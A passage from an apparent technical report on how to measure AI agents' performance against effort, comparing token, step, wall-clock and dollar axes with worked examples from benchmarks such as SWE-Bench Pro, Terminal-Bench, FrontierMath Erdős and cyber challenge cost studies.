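The balance between input and output costs cannot be carried over from one evaluation to another. Smékal concludes that trimming the input saves little and that reducing the number of turns addresses most of the cost, but he cautions that his percentages depend on the prices and the cache hit rate. His conclusion would be poor advice for the invented run, where input accounts for 83% of the cost. Bai and colleagues, whose agents used a different scaffold and mostly older models, also found that input dominated the cost, even with caching.

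His data also show that turns are only an approximate substitute for cost. Among 2,390 successful runs, turns and cost had a correlation of 0.953 on logarithmic scales, so Smékal treats turns as a proxy for spending. But when he cut a full task description down to a short user story, turns rose by 16.4% and cost by 29.7%. Turn counts alone would have understated the increase in cost by almost half.

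### What "input" and "total" include

Software packages use the same names for different token counts, so an evaluator who combines their logs can be wrong by a large factor. In Inspect's logs, the input token field excludes cached tokens, and UK AISI tells users to add cache reads and writes to get the full input. Pydantic's agent library includes cached tokens in its input count. The run above has an input of at most 202,000 tokens under Inspect's convention and 10.3 million under Pydantic's.

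Inspect is not entirely consistent about what counts as input. In the formula for a weighted token limit, "input" does include cached text. Under a limit that weights input at one tenth and output in full, the run above would count as 1.08 million tokens. Recalculating that figure from the log's input field would give 70,200 or less.

Definitions of the total also differ. AG2, a framework for building agents, defines the total in *TokenUsage* as input plus output, without cached tokens. According to its documentation, this matches what most providers charge for in their price tables. By that definition, the run above used at most 252,000 tokens, about a fortieth of the 10.35 million that the model processed. The excluded tokens accounted for more than two thirds of the bill.

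Published figures can be ambiguous in the same way. *WorkFactory* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected recordings of agents doing professional tasks in order to train other models. The recordings average 57 turns and 136,180 "total tokens", or about 2,400 tokens per turn. That is close to the 2,000 that each step adds in the invented run, so the figure probably counts each piece of text once. If the model re-read the whole conversation at every turn, it would have processed roughly 3.8 million tokens, 28 times as many. Both numbers are reasonable, but only the larger one belongs on an axis of total tokens, because most evaluators of agents count text each time the model reads it.

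## Tokens and agent steps as the axis

An evaluator who uses tokens as the axis still has to decide which tokens to count. The main options are total tokens, new tokens (which exclude cached input), and output tokens. A study may need more than one of these counts. McFadyen and colleagues plot their capability curves against total tokens, but use output tokens to compare how efficiently models solve a task.

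### What each token count leaves out

The table applies the three counts to the invented 100-step run from the previous section.

| Count | By step 50 | By step 100 | What the count leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total tokens | 2.68 million | 10.35 million | Which part of the text was new |
| New tokens | 127,000 | 252,000 | The re-reading of a long conversation |
| Output tokens | 25,000 | 50,000 | Everything the agent read |

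Between steps 50 and 100, output and new tokens roughly double, while total tokens nearly quadruple. If an agent's score rises by 6 points over that stretch, it gains about 20 points per tenfold increase in output tokens and about 10 points per tenfold increase in total tokens.

Total tokens depend heavily on how the scaffold manages the conversation. If the scaffold summarized the conversation after step 50, the agent would seem to have succeeded with about half the effort, even though it wrote the same text and ran the same commands.

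The count of new tokens depends on the provider's cache. Suppose a slow tool delays step 100 long enough for the provider to delete the cached text. The model then has to process 200,000 old tokens again, and the count of new tokens rises from 252,000 to 452,000, although total tokens stay the same. An evaluator can avoid this by counting each piece of text once from the saved conversation instead of relying on the provider's cache figures.

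Output token counts are unaffected by summaries and caches, but they exclude the text an agent reads. An agent that searches a hundred long documents and writes a one-line answer therefore appears to have done almost no work.

When a model answers a single short question without tools, its output tokens nearly equal its total tokens. McFadyen and colleagues rely on this to mark the output limits from published evaluations on an axis of total tokens, at 64,000 for Humanity's Last Exam and 16,000 for HealthBench. Total tokens also include the input, so the marks belong somewhat further to the right, and the study may slightly overstate the gains beyond the usual budget.

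### Why a token differs between models

A tokenizer splits text into tokens using a fixed list of words and fragments. A long word may be one token for one model and four for another. Developers sometimes change the tokenizer between versions of the same model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it warned that the same input could produce 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as on Opus 4.6, depending on the type of content. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says the same text produces about 30% more tokens than on Sonnet 4.6 and tells developers to recount tokens instead of reusing old counts.

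The increase can be larger for some texts. Willison, in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, adapted a tool to count the same text under several Claude models. Jellyfish Research's *The Opus 4.7 Tokenizer Tax*, a company newsletter, reports that he found 46% more tokens in Opus 4.7's own system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives. This is only one document, but it suggests that evaluators should recount the text of their own runs rather than apply a general correction.

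On a logarithmic axis, 30% more tokens shifts a curve to the right by 0.11 of a tenfold increase. If the curve rises by 10 points per tenfold increase, the newer model loses about 1.1 points at any fixed budget. That is small compared with the gain from a budget ten or a hundred times larger, but it could reverse the ranking of two similar models. Under a cap of 10 million tokens, Sonnet 5 can process only as much text as Sonnet 4.6 could with 7.7 million. A scaffold that summarises the conversation at a fixed number of tokens will also do so after less text.

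Other changes between versions can also affect token counts. Opus 4.7 reasons more than Opus 4.6 at high effort settings, particularly late in agent runs, so it produces more output. Anthropic nevertheless reports that token usage improved at every setting on an internal coding evaluation. Reasoning is on by default in Sonnet 5 but was off by default in Sonnet 4.6. If an evaluator reran an old script on Sonnet 5 without specifying a reasoning mode, the change in token count would come partly from the tokenizer and partly from the reasoning.

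Counting all the text with one common tokenizer would separate these effects, but the evaluator often can't see all the text. Anthropic never shows developers the model's raw reasoning. They receive a summary or nothing at all, and in either case they pay for the full reasoning, according to Anthropic's 2025 documentation. Suppose a model reasons for 2,000 tokens, returns a 200-token summary and writes a 100-token command. The evaluator sees 300 tokens but pays for 2,100, so an axis of visible text would show only a seventh of the tokens billed. Billed tokens are the better count, although nobody outside the company can check them or recount them with another tokenizer.

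Total tokens also depend on whether old reasoning stays in the input. According to Anthropic's 2025 documentation, the model's reasoning stays in the input during a series of tool calls, but reasoning from earlier messages is removed and no longer billed. A scaffold that splits a run into many separate exchanges could therefore show fewer total tokens than one that keeps the agent in a single series of tool calls.

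Even if every model split text the same way, the computation per token would differ between models. A common rule of thumb is that a model performs about two arithmetic operations per token for each active parameter, meaning each number learned in training that the model uses for that token. By this rule, a token from a model with 200 billion active parameters takes 20 times as much computation as one from a model with 10 billion. Many developers don't publish active parameter counts for their leading models, so evaluators usually can't convert tokens into operations.

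The rule doesn't hold for cached input, because the model reuses most of the computation from when it first processed the text. Cached input made up about 98% of the tokens in the invented run, so total tokens are a poor measure of computation even for a single model. They better measure how much text was in the model's context, summed over all its calls.

### What a step contains

Counting steps avoids most of these difficulties because the evaluator only has to count calls to the model, which requires no tokenizer, price list or access to hidden reasoning. Evaluators can often count steps from old logs even if nobody recorded token use.

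A difference can also be easier to detect in steps than in spending. Smékal removed the acceptance scenarios, which are concrete examples of correct behaviour, from his task descriptions. Turns rose by 7.0%, with a 90% credible interval (the range that contains the true effect with 90% probability) of 1.6% to 14.1%. Cost rose by 11.6%, but its interval was −5.3% to 32.3%, so the same runs did not establish that cost had changed. The evidence on turns is not strong either, since the 95% interval just includes zero.

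The main weakness of steps is that the scaffold determines how much one step can contain. In the experiments by McFadyen and colleagues, a single model call could use up to 16,000 tokens of reasoning and last up to 90 minutes.

Suppose the agent in the invented run had planned all 100 commands in advance and sent them twenty at a time, writing the same text and getting the same results.

| Count | One command per step | Twenty commands per step |
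|---|---|---|
| Steps | 100 | 5 |
| Total tokens | 10.35 million | 0.47 million |
| New tokens | 252,000 | 214,000 |
| Output tokens | 50,000 | 50,000 |

Steps fall by a factor of 20, while output tokens don't change. Total tokens fall by a factor of 22 because the model re-reads the conversation only at each new step. Measuring effort in total tokens instead of steps therefore doesn't remove the scaffold's influence. Few real agents could combine this many commands in one step, since they need to see the result of one command before choosing the next, but many can combine several file searches or tests.

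More reasoning within each step can also reduce the number of steps. Removing the acceptance scenarios raised the number of turns by 20.1% at Kimi K3's lowest reasoning setting, but by only 2.1% at its highest. Smékal attributes this to the model reasoning at length at the highest setting, whatever the description contains. The average cost per run rose from about $0.12 at the lowest setting to $0.56 at the highest. A step axis would miss any part of that increase that came from longer steps.

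### How closely steps track cost and tokens

If the model, scaffold and prices stay the same, steps can be a reasonable proxy for cost. Smékal found a correlation of 0.953 between log turns and log cost, so turns account for about 91% of the variation in log cost. However, all of his runs used one model (Kimi K3), one scaffold (mini-swe-agent) and one price list, and the correlation covers only solved runs. A failed run that repeats itself until it reaches a cap may have a different cost per turn.

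Even under these conditions, a turn cost much more on some tasks than on others. Dividing each task's median cost by its median number of turns gives about 0.9 cents per turn for the cheapest of the five tasks and 3.1 cents for the most expensive. One task took a median of 35 turns and cost $0.46, while another took 30 turns and cost $0.72, so ranking these two tasks by turns reverses their order by cost. The overall correlation is high partly because the tasks range from short, cheap ones to long, expensive ones.

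Converting steps into tokens is harder still. The earlier estimates for SWE-Bench Pro, 473,000 total tokens for a cap of 50 turns and 16 million for a cap of 250, depend on how McFadyen and colleagues averaged the token counts. For each model, they averaged the counts at each cap over tasks and runs, then took the median across models.

The resulting ratio, about 34 times the tokens for five times the turns, is more than re-reading alone can explain. If every step adds the same amount of text and the scaffold never shortens the conversation, input grows at most with the number of pairs of steps, and the largest possible ratio is

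$$\frac{250 \times 249}{50 \times 49} \approx 25.4.$$

The opening instructions would lower this ratio, because their contribution grows only in proportion to the number of steps. The study also used context compaction, which would lower it further. Either later steps added more text than earlier ones, or the two averages describe different sets of runs.

How the evaluator counts short runs could make a large difference here. Suppose one run ends at turn 40 after 0.4 million tokens, and another reaches turn 250 after 16 million. The average for the 250-turn cap is 8.2 million tokens if the evaluator includes both runs, but 16 million if it includes only runs that reached the cap. McFadyen and colleagues do not say which method they used. Their agents could also keep submitting answers after the first, whereas the SWE-Bench Pro leaderboard allows only one submission. The later turns may therefore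 have involved different work.

They treat the converted figures as rough reference points for marking the usual budgets on their graphs and calculating how much scores rise beyond those budgets. An evaluator who needs to convert a turn cap into tokens should measure tokens per turn on runs from the same model and scaffold, and state what happens to runs that end early.

### Gains on a token axis and a turn axis

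AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes a joint study in which AISI measured effort in tokens and Irregular measured it in turns. Both tested frontier models released before and during November 2025, each on a selection of its own private tasks. AISI allowed up to 50 million total tokens per run, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns. AISI used context compaction, and Irregular used a similar method.

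Success rates kept rising at large budgets on both axes, and the newer models gained more than the older ones. AISI concludes that recent models can productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than is typical in the field. AISI's runs cost around $10 each on average, with none above $60. Irregular's average costs ranged from under $1 on easier challenges to around $20 on most hard ones, and approached $100 on a few.

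The study doesn't show how to convert between tokens and turns, because the two organisations used different tasks and did not plot the same runs in both units. AISI cautions that it couldn't precisely separate the scaffold's effect from the model's, that it had too few runs to estimate exact success rates, and that the results may not apply outside cyber tasks. It notes that METR, which evaluates AI systems on long tasks, has results suggesting that some software engineering tasks may not benefit in the same way.

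The finding that large budgets bring extra successes probably doesn't depend on whether budgets are measured in tokens or turns. Both counts only increase during a run, so a success that takes many turns has usually also taken many tokens.

The size of the gain does depend on the unit. AISI found that success rises roughly with the logarithm of total tokens, so that each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points. Write the score as $a + b\log_{10} T$, where $T$ is total tokens, and suppose that tokens grow as a power $p$ of the number of steps $k$, so that $T = ck^p$. The score is then

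$$a + b\log_{10}(ck^p) = (a + b\log_{10} c) + bp\log_{10} k.$$

The curve is a straight line whether it is plotted against tokens or steps, but it is $p$ times as steep against steps. If the scaffold summarises regularly, $p$ is close to 1. The SWE-Bench Pro conversion implies that $p$ is about 2.2.

AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 18 points per tenfold increase in tokens. The gain per tenfold increase in steps would be about 18 points if $p$ is 1 and 39 points if $p$ is 2.2. A reader who compares a slope from AISI with one from Irregular could mistake the effect of the different axes for a difference between the models or tasks.

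### Gains by submission and by token

Some evaluators let an agent submit several answers in one run, so the number of submissions can serve as a coarse step count. McFadyen and colleagues measured gains over both submissions and tokens. In the table, the submission gain is the improvement from the first answer to the best one, and the token gain is the improvement from the usual published budget to the study's own cap.

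| Benchmark | Submission gain, in points | Submissions needed for 90% of that gain | Token gain, in points | Token range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 14.2 | 3 | 0.3 | 16,000 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 14.4 | 3–4 | 0.3 | 16 million to 30 million |
| TerminalBench | 10.4 | 5–14 | 1.3 | 7.3 million to 10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 17.3 | 12–13 | 11.9 | 64,000 to 5 million |
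| FrontierMath | 6.4 | 3 | 11.7 | 1 million to 10 million |

On HealthBench, repeated submission appears to help a lot, while extra tokens appear to help very little. Both results can be true because the submission gain is measured from the first answer, while the token gain is measured from 16,000 tokens, by which time most of the improvement has probably happened.

HealthBench answers are short enough for this explanation to work. McFadyen and colleagues also split a fixed budget among ten independent runs. On HealthBench, the ten runs started to beat a single long run at a total of about 23,000 tokens, or 2,300 per run, which suggests that an agent can often answer within 2,300 tokens. Three such answers in one run would take at most about 14,000 tokens, even if the agent re-read its earlier answers each time. Three submissions are enough for 90% of the gain, so nearly all of the gain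 would come before the token comparison begins.

The two HealthBench figures also use different scales. The token gain is on the benchmark's own scale, where an answer earns a share of the available points. For the submission gain, McFadyen and colleagues converted each score to a pass or a fail, with the pass mark at the median score of 0.38. Small improvements near the pass mark can produce large gains in the pass rate. If three runs in ten improve from 0.36 to 0.40, the mean score rises by 1.2 points, but the pass rate rises by 30 points.

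SWE-Bench Pro shows nearly the same contrast even though it is pass-or-fail on both measures, so a difference in range can be enough to produce the contrast. Its token comparison starts at 16 million tokens, by which point most agents that could solve a task had already done so.

On FrontierMath, by contrast, extra tokens helped more than extra submissions, although the benchmark had only twelve problems. This may be because an agent that works past 1 million tokens before submitting a correct first answer adds to the token gain but not to the submission gain.

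The gains from repeated submission also assume that someone can identify the best answer. On HealthBench, agents often reached a good answer and then submitted a worse one. Scoring only the first or last answer lowered results more on HealthBench than on any other benchmark, and made no difference on SWE-Bench Pro. A user who can't grade medical answers would therefore gain less from repeated submission than the 14.2 points measured.

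### When steps are part of the score

In ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small games without instructions, the number of actions affects the score. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines an action as a move that the agent submits to the game, so reasoning, tool calls and retries inside the model don't count. Since the game defines the action, a scaffold can't lower the count by sending several moves at once. The count also works for human players, who have no token count.

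Each completed level earns a score that depends on how the agent's number of actions, $a$, compares with a human reference, $h$. The reference is the upper-median count among first-time players who completed the level. *VISTA* (2026), a study that uses the official scoring software, gives the formula as

$$S = \min\left(1.15, \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right).$$

An agent scores 25% for the level if it needs twice as many actions as the human reference, and about 6% if it needs four times as many. To limit costs, the ARC Prize Foundation stops the agent at five times the human count, where a success would earn only 4%. The cap therefore has little effect on the score, but it prevents us from knowing whether the agent would eventually have finished the level.

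A score depends on the reference count as well as the formula. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) uses a similar squared ratio for another benchmark, AGI Maze, but sets the reference at 70% of the maximum steps allowed, which it calls a pragmatic threshold rather than a calibrated human baseline. An agent that solves a maze on the last permitted step still earns 49 points out of 100, so scores on the two benchmarks are not comparable.

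Plotting a score of this kind against actions would count the same effort twice. Late successes add very little to the score, so the curve would flatten even if the agent kept completing levels at a steady rate. The ARC Prize Foundation's leaderboard instead plots the score against cost, which also reflects the reasoning that the action count leaves out. Evaluators who want actions on the horizontal axis can plot the share of levels completed, without deducting for extra moves.

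## Wall-clock time as the axis

Token and step counts depend mainly on what the agent and its scaffold do. Wall-clock time also depends on how busy the provider's servers are, how fast the test machine is and how many runs the evaluator starts at once. Two runs that do identical work can therefore take very different amounts of time.

### What elapsed time includes

| Part of the elapsed time | What determines it | Does it belong to the system tested? |
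|---|---|---|
| The model reads input and writes output | The amount of text, and the speed of the provider's hardware | The amount does, the speed only partly |
| Tools run | The commands the agent chose, and the machine that runs them | Yes, on a stated machine |
| Requests queue at the provider | Demand from other customers | No |
| The scaffold waits at a rate limit | The evaluator's account and the number of simultaneous runs | No |
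| Requests fail and the scaffold retries them | Usually the provider's load | No, unless the request itself was faulty |

A rate limit is the provider's cap on the requests or tokens an account may use per minute. An evaluator who starts 100 runs at once may reach this limit and slow down every run, even though each agent does the same work it would do alone.

Server load can change scores as well as times. gu-log's *Anthropic Exposes AI Benchmarks' Dirty Secret* (2026), a summary of experiments at Anthropic, reports that response times varied with traffic and time of day, and that pass rates fluctuated as a result. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) found that infrastructure can change scores by several percentage points, sometimes more than the gap between the top models. The experiments also varied the memory available to the agent, so that figure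 covers more than the effect of speed.

An evaluator can subtract the waits that the evaluation software recognises, as Inspect does when it counts working time. Queueing inside the provider's system is harder to remove, because from outside it looks like slow generation. Software testers faced a similar choice in the 1970s, when John Musa proposed measuring failures against execution time (the processor time a program uses) because calendar time did not account for how heavily people used the program (Lyu, 2002, *Software Reliability Theory*).

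The parts of wall-clock time don't always add up to the total, because some overlap. In the Terminal-Bench set-up in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, a command keeps running while the model thinks, and the agent has to read the screen to find out whether the command has finished. A faster model may check the screen more often during a three-minute command, and so use more steps and tokens just to wait.

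### The same work in less time

Faster chips shorten a run without changing what the agent does. Run time also depends on how many customers' requests the provider processes together in a batch. A larger batch usually produces more text per chip, but each customer waits longer for a reply. Some providers also sell a fast mode, which serves the same model at a higher speed and price.

The invented 100-step run from earlier took 2,000 seconds, half of it spent writing and half running tools. Suppose a fast mode doubles the writing speed and triples every token price. The run now takes 1,500 seconds and costs $21.93 instead of $7.31. It uses the same number of steps and tokens, but a time axis shows 25% less effort and a dollar axis shows three times as much.

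The time falls by only a quarter because the tools are no faster. If the model takes $g$ seconds per step and the tools take $u$, a service that is $f$ times as fast cuts the step from $g + u$ to

$$\frac{g}{f} + u.$$

Running agents in parallel has a larger effect. Ten agents that each take 30 steps use about as many tokens as one agent that takes 100 steps, because each of the ten re-reads a shorter conversation.

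| | One agent, 100 steps | Ten agents, 30 steps each |
|---|---|---|
| Total tokens | 10.35 million | 10.05 million |
| Elapsed time | 33 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Summed agent time | 33 minutes | 100 minutes |

The evaluator has to choose between elapsed time and summed agent time. The ten agents take less than a third of the single agent's elapsed time, but three times its summed agent time. Elapsed time is the better choice if the decision involves a deadline, and summed agent time is better if the evaluator wants to know how much work the agents did. In both cases, readers need to know how many agents ran at once.

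McFadyen and colleagues split TerminalBench's budget of 10 million tokens among ten runs and counted a task as solved if any run solved it. The average success rate rose from 65.7% to 72.0%, but Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. On an axis of elapsed time, its two curves would probably cross, with the ten agents ahead early and the single agent ahead by the end.

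### How a time cap rewards fast service

Suppose an evaluator stops every run after 15 minutes. The benchmark has ten tasks, which need 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 steps. The evaluator tests the same agent with two providers, one of which serves the model twice as fast.

| | Ordinary service | Model served twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Time per step | 20 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Steps in 15 minutes | 45 | 60 |
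| Total tokens in 15 minutes | 2.18 million | 3.81 million |
| Tasks solved | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The faster service raises the score from 40% to 60%, although the agent is no more capable. It can also reverse a ranking. A weaker model that needs 20% more steps for every task would solve five tasks with the faster service, more than the better model solves with the ordinary one. Under a cap on steps or tokens, the weaker model could not score higher.

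### Terminal-Bench's time limits

Terminal-Bench 2.0 gives each of its 89 tasks its own time limit. According to McFadyen and colleagues, the limits run from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours, with a median of 15 minutes. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) lists the limits for the 30 tasks labelled hard: 15 minutes for twelve tasks, 30 minutes for ten, an hour for seven and two hours for one.

McFadyen and colleagues used their own runs to convert these limits into total tokens, as they did for the turn caps on SWE-Bench Pro. The shortest limit came to about 1 million tokens and the longest to about 7.3 million.

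The conversion assumes that providers served the models about as fast in these runs as in the leaderboard runs. It also assumes that the agents worked similarly, although here too the leaderboard allows only one submission. The conversion uses one figure for all models, their median, so the marks are too far right for a slow model and too far left for a fast one.

The upper figure is particularly hard to interpret. One million tokens in 10 minutes is about 1,700 per second, but 7.3 million in 3.3 hours is only about 600. An agent normally processes more tokens per second as its conversation grows, at least until the scaffold summarises it. The most likely reason for the drop is that many runs ended well before 3.3 hours and the average includes their final totals. An agent that worked for the full 3.3 hours might use far more than 7.3 million tokens.

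McFadyen and colleagues measure TerminalBench's 1.3-point gain from this upper figure. But at least half the tasks have limits of 15 minutes or less, which is close to the 1 million end of the range, so the gain over what the leaderboard allows is probably larger. The limits are also somewhat uncertain, because the same study's review of earlier evaluations lists a default of about 6 minutes and a maximum of two hours for this benchmark.

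Some evidence suggests that the time limits held scores down. According to *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, a summary of how Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, models on slower services complete fewer steps in the time allowed. GPT-5.4 rose from 68.3% to 75.3% with four-hour limits and a corrected set of tasks. The corrections may account for much of that rise, since one combination of model and scaffold improved by 12.1% with version 2.1, which repaired 28 tasks (Terminal-Bench, 2026).

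The scaffold also affects how many runs reach the limit. A published log from Harbor, the software that runs the benchmark, covers one task with a limit of about 15 minutes. Claude Opus 4.7 appears to have timed out in three of five runs with the scaffold Claude Code, averaging a score of 0.60, and in all five with Terminus 2, averaging zero. Since 0.60 means three successes and only two runs finished in time, at least one timed-out run must have succeeded. GPT-5.5 was ahead on a time axis, solving the task every time in just under nine minutes, but behind on a dollar axis, at three times the cost of Opus 4.7 with Claude Code.

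Changing the time limit makes results harder to compare. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) allowed five hours per run on version 2.1 and compared its scores with its own baseline and with the official leaderboard. The leaderboard entries presumably kept to the benchmark's own limits, so only the baseline scores are directly comparable.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 largely avoids this problem. The Terminal-Bench team ran the tasks with ample resources and then chose settings that did not affect the scores. Every task now has an eight-hour limit, which frontier models rarely or never reach. Fast service therefore no longer gives much advantage, but the limit does little to control effort, so reports should give a token count or cost alongside each score.

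### When time is the right unit

A defender's response time is one example of a fixed time window. Suppose a company's security team shuts out intruders four hours after the first alarm. The evaluator can read the curve at four hours, provided the clock starts with the first action that would raise the alarm. Preparation before that action doesn't count toward the four hours. An attacker may pay for fast service and run many agents at once, so a test of one agent at ordinary speed could overstate how long the defenders have.

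Evaluators must treat waits differently when the agent has an operational deadline. If an agent has to finish a report before an office opens, time spent on queues and retries counts in full, because a late report is useless whatever the reason. The evaluator should repeat the runs at different times of day and state how often the agent finishes in time, since the average time could look acceptable even if one report in five were late.

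Time is also informative when tools take up most of the run. An agent that starts a two-hour simulation and waits for the result uses almost no tokens, so a token axis would make the task look easy. Token curves may also cover such tasks poorly because of limits on tool calls. McFadyen and colleagues ended any tool call that lasted longer than three minutes, which would interrupt a long simulation unless the agent ran it in the background.

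### Caps in two units

Some evaluators limit time and money together. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 unsolved mathematical problems, for which an agent must write a proof that a computer can check. Each model gets one attempt per problem, limited to $300 or 72 hours of working time, whichever it reaches first.

With limits of $300 and 72 hours, an agent reaches the time limit first only if it spends less than about $4.17 per hour. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that GPT-6 Astra solved one problem for $218 in 15 hours and another for $247 in 16 hours, or about $15 per hour. Its other 66 attempts all ended at the dollar limit, even though that limit was looser than intended. OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices, so the software used those of a cheaper model, and the failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572 each.

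If these results were plotted against time, the curve would reach 3% at 16 hours and stay flat until 72 hours. Every attempt had stopped before 72 hours, so the flat stretch is not evidence of a plateau. In further attempts with larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra solved another problem after 41 hours, at a cost of $617.

The curve is harder to read when different runs hit different limits. Suppose an evaluator uses the same two caps for ten runs of another agent:

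- Four runs succeed before they have spent $150.
- Three runs with slow tools reach 72 hours after spending $150 each.
- One run succeeds at $250, after 17 hours.
- Two runs reach $300 after 20 hours.

The success rate is 50% on both axes, but different runs are censored on each. At $300, the three slow runs might have succeeded with their remaining money, so the true rate is between 50% and 80%. At 72 hours, those three runs have failed, but the two that ran out of money might have succeeded if they had run the full 72 hours, so the true rate is between 50% and 70%. The evaluator can work out these ranges only if the log records which cap stopped each run.

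The slow runs probably also involve different tasks from the rest, so it would be risky to assume they would have succeeded as often as the runs that continued past $150.

The caps can also influence the agent's behaviour. On FrontierMath Erdős, the agent can check how much time and money it has left. Because of the stand-in prices, GPT-6 Astra was shown about $140 left when it had actually spent its $300. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that it might have worked differently if it had been shown the true figure.

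## Dollars as the axis

A dollar axis shows how much each run had cost by the time it succeeded. It puts models with different tokenizers and speeds on one scale, and anyone with a budget can understand it. Its weakness is that every figure depends on the provider's prices, which can change suddenly while the recorded runs stay the same.

### The cost of a run

The evaluator multiplies each kind of token by its price, then adds the charges for tools and machines:

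$$C = \sum_{c} p_c\,n_c + \sum_{k} q_k\,u_k + m\,h.$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of tokens in class $c$ and $p_c$ is the price per token. The classes are new input, cached input, output and cache writes, if the provider charges for them. The agent makes $u_k$ calls to tool $k$ at a price of $q_k$ each, and occupies the test machine for $h$ hours at $m$ dollars per hour. For the invented 100-step run, the tokens cost $7.31. A test machine at 20 cents an hour would add 11 cents over the run's 33 minutes.

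Tools can cost far more than that. *Beyond Success Rate* tested agents on Cybench, a set of 39 offensive security challenges, and on BOTS v1, a public set of 31 scored questions about recorded security incidents. For the incident questions, it separates inference spend (the cost of the model's tokens) from tool spend. A web search costs 0.5 cents, a preview of a domain's ownership history costs 2.58 cents, and the full history costs $1.29. The study prices commands, Python and log searches at zero, and leaves out the cost of servers, storage and the analysts who would review the answers.

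One full ownership history costs more than the lower cap of $0.80 that the study applied when it replayed completed runs. An agent could buy up to three per question, for $3.87 in total. During the original runs, Inspect enforced the cap and counted only tokens, so an agent with a cap of $2.10 could in principle have spent about $6.

*Beyond Success Rate* plots the incident scores against inference spend alone and then against inference and tool spend combined. For several models, the two curves differ enough that a reader who saw only inference spend would underestimate what those models' answers cost. The evaluators cached the responses to ownership requests to avoid paying for them twice, but still counted the full price in every run. The combined curves therefore include the tools at the price a new user would pay, which is more than the evaluators paid.

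Separating the two kinds of spending also helps explain why a larger budget may not raise the score. When the evaluators doubled DeepSeek v4 Flash's cap on the incident questions from $2.10 to $4.20, the agent made 11% more tool calls, but its score rose only from 73.0% to 73.9% (95% interval for the change, −4.9 to +6.9 points). The study suggests that extra money on these questions often pays for more searches after the agent has missed the key piece of evidence.

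### What a list price measures

A provider's list price per token is its computing cost plus a margin, or less than that cost if the provider is subsidising its customers. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and warns that posted prices may be far from cost in a market with subsidised and strategic pricing. A dollar axis therefore doesn't measure computation. Two agents that need the same computation will appear at different points on the axis if one's provider sells at a loss and the other's sells at a large profit.

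Many customers also pay less than the list price. Zhu mentions discounts for cached text, batched work and volume commitments, as well as private agreements with large companies. The sizes of these discounts aren't public. A 50% discount on everything would shift a customer's whole curve left by 0.3 decades on a log axis.

A model may not have a single list price. One model in Zhu's data had several prices at release: the developer's discounted launch price, the developer's price as recorded by an aggregator, and resellers' prices. *Beyond Success Rate* used the average price of three providers for each of its open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Using the cheapest provider's price instead would produce a different curve from the same runs.

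People who run an open-weight model on their own machines pay by the hour, not by the token. Suppose a server costs $20 an hour. The invented run would cost $11.11 if it had the server to itself for about 33 minutes, but only 56 cents if 20 such runs shared the server without slowing down. The list price of $7.31 is between the two. To estimate the cost for these users, the evaluator needs to state how busy the machines are, which a token record alone doesn't show.

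### Expected cost per success

The capability curve on a dollar axis shows how often a run succeeds within a given cost. An actor who can keep trying also needs to know what a success costs on average, including all the failures before it. Irregular's expected cost per success measures this. It equals the average cost per run, $\bar{C}$, divided by the success rate, $p$:

$$K = \frac{\text{total cost of all runs}}{\text{number of successes}} = \frac{\bar{C}}{p}.$$

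Irregular gives two cases from its own cyber challenges.

| | Cryptography challenge | Network challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 1.7% | 4.16% |
| Average cost per run | $3.81 | $40.18 |
| Average cost of a successful run | $2.87 | $7.15 |
| Cap on steps | 100 | 1,000 |
| Expected cost per success | $224 | $965 |

The cryptography challenge looks harder by success rate, but a success on it costs less than a quarter as much. Failed runs account for about 99% of the expected cost in both cases. Irregular argues that evaluators should treat a challenge as practically solved if the cost is manageable despite a low success rate.

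The average cost can mislead an actor who is planning a budget. If every attempt at the cryptography challenge has an independent 1.7% chance of success, an actor who spends the expected $224 still has about a 37% chance of never succeeding. A 95% chance of success takes about 175 attempts and $666, roughly three times the expected cost.

The estimate is also very uncertain when successes are rare. A rate of 4.16% could come from a single success in 24 runs. If it did, the 95% interval for the true rate would run from 0.1% to 21%, and the expected cost could range from about $190 to $38,000. Evaluators should report the number of runs and successes alongside the estimate.

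Averaging over many tasks creates another problem, as the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in *Beyond Success Rate* show. In its first test on Cybench, Sol solved only 9.4% of the challenges because it refused to continue in 106 of 117 runs. Refusals cost almost nothing, so Sol had the lowest cost per success of all the models, about a third of that of GPT-5.5, which solved 94.1%. Someone who needed a particular challenge solved could not rely on Sol's low figure, because the model might refuse that challenge every time. The expected cost is much more informative when calculated for one task at a time.

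### Where the measure applies

The measure suits attackers who can retry freely and are limited mainly by cost. According to Irregular, a failed attempt may have few consequences for them because it often leaves the target unchanged, it is hard to prove who was responsible, and defenders have to pick out real attacks from harmless traffic.

A dollar axis is much less useful for a state-backed group attacking one well-defended system, where a failed attempt could close off the route in or cause a political crisis.

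Irregular also acknowledges that a challenge that costs $500 today might cost $50 in a year, and that test environments often lack the active defences and monitoring of a live system, which affect both the cost and the likelihood of success. It recommends adding a safety margin for attackers with better methods, and either repeating the tests regularly or publishing token counts so that readers can update the cost.

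If no run succeeds, the formula divides by zero, but the evaluator can still calculate a lower bound. When $n$ runs all fail, a true success rate above about $3/n$ is unlikely, because a rate that high would produce $n$ failures in a row only about 5% of the time. Dividing the average cost per run by $3/n$ gives

$$K \gtrsim \frac{\text{total spent}}{3}.$$

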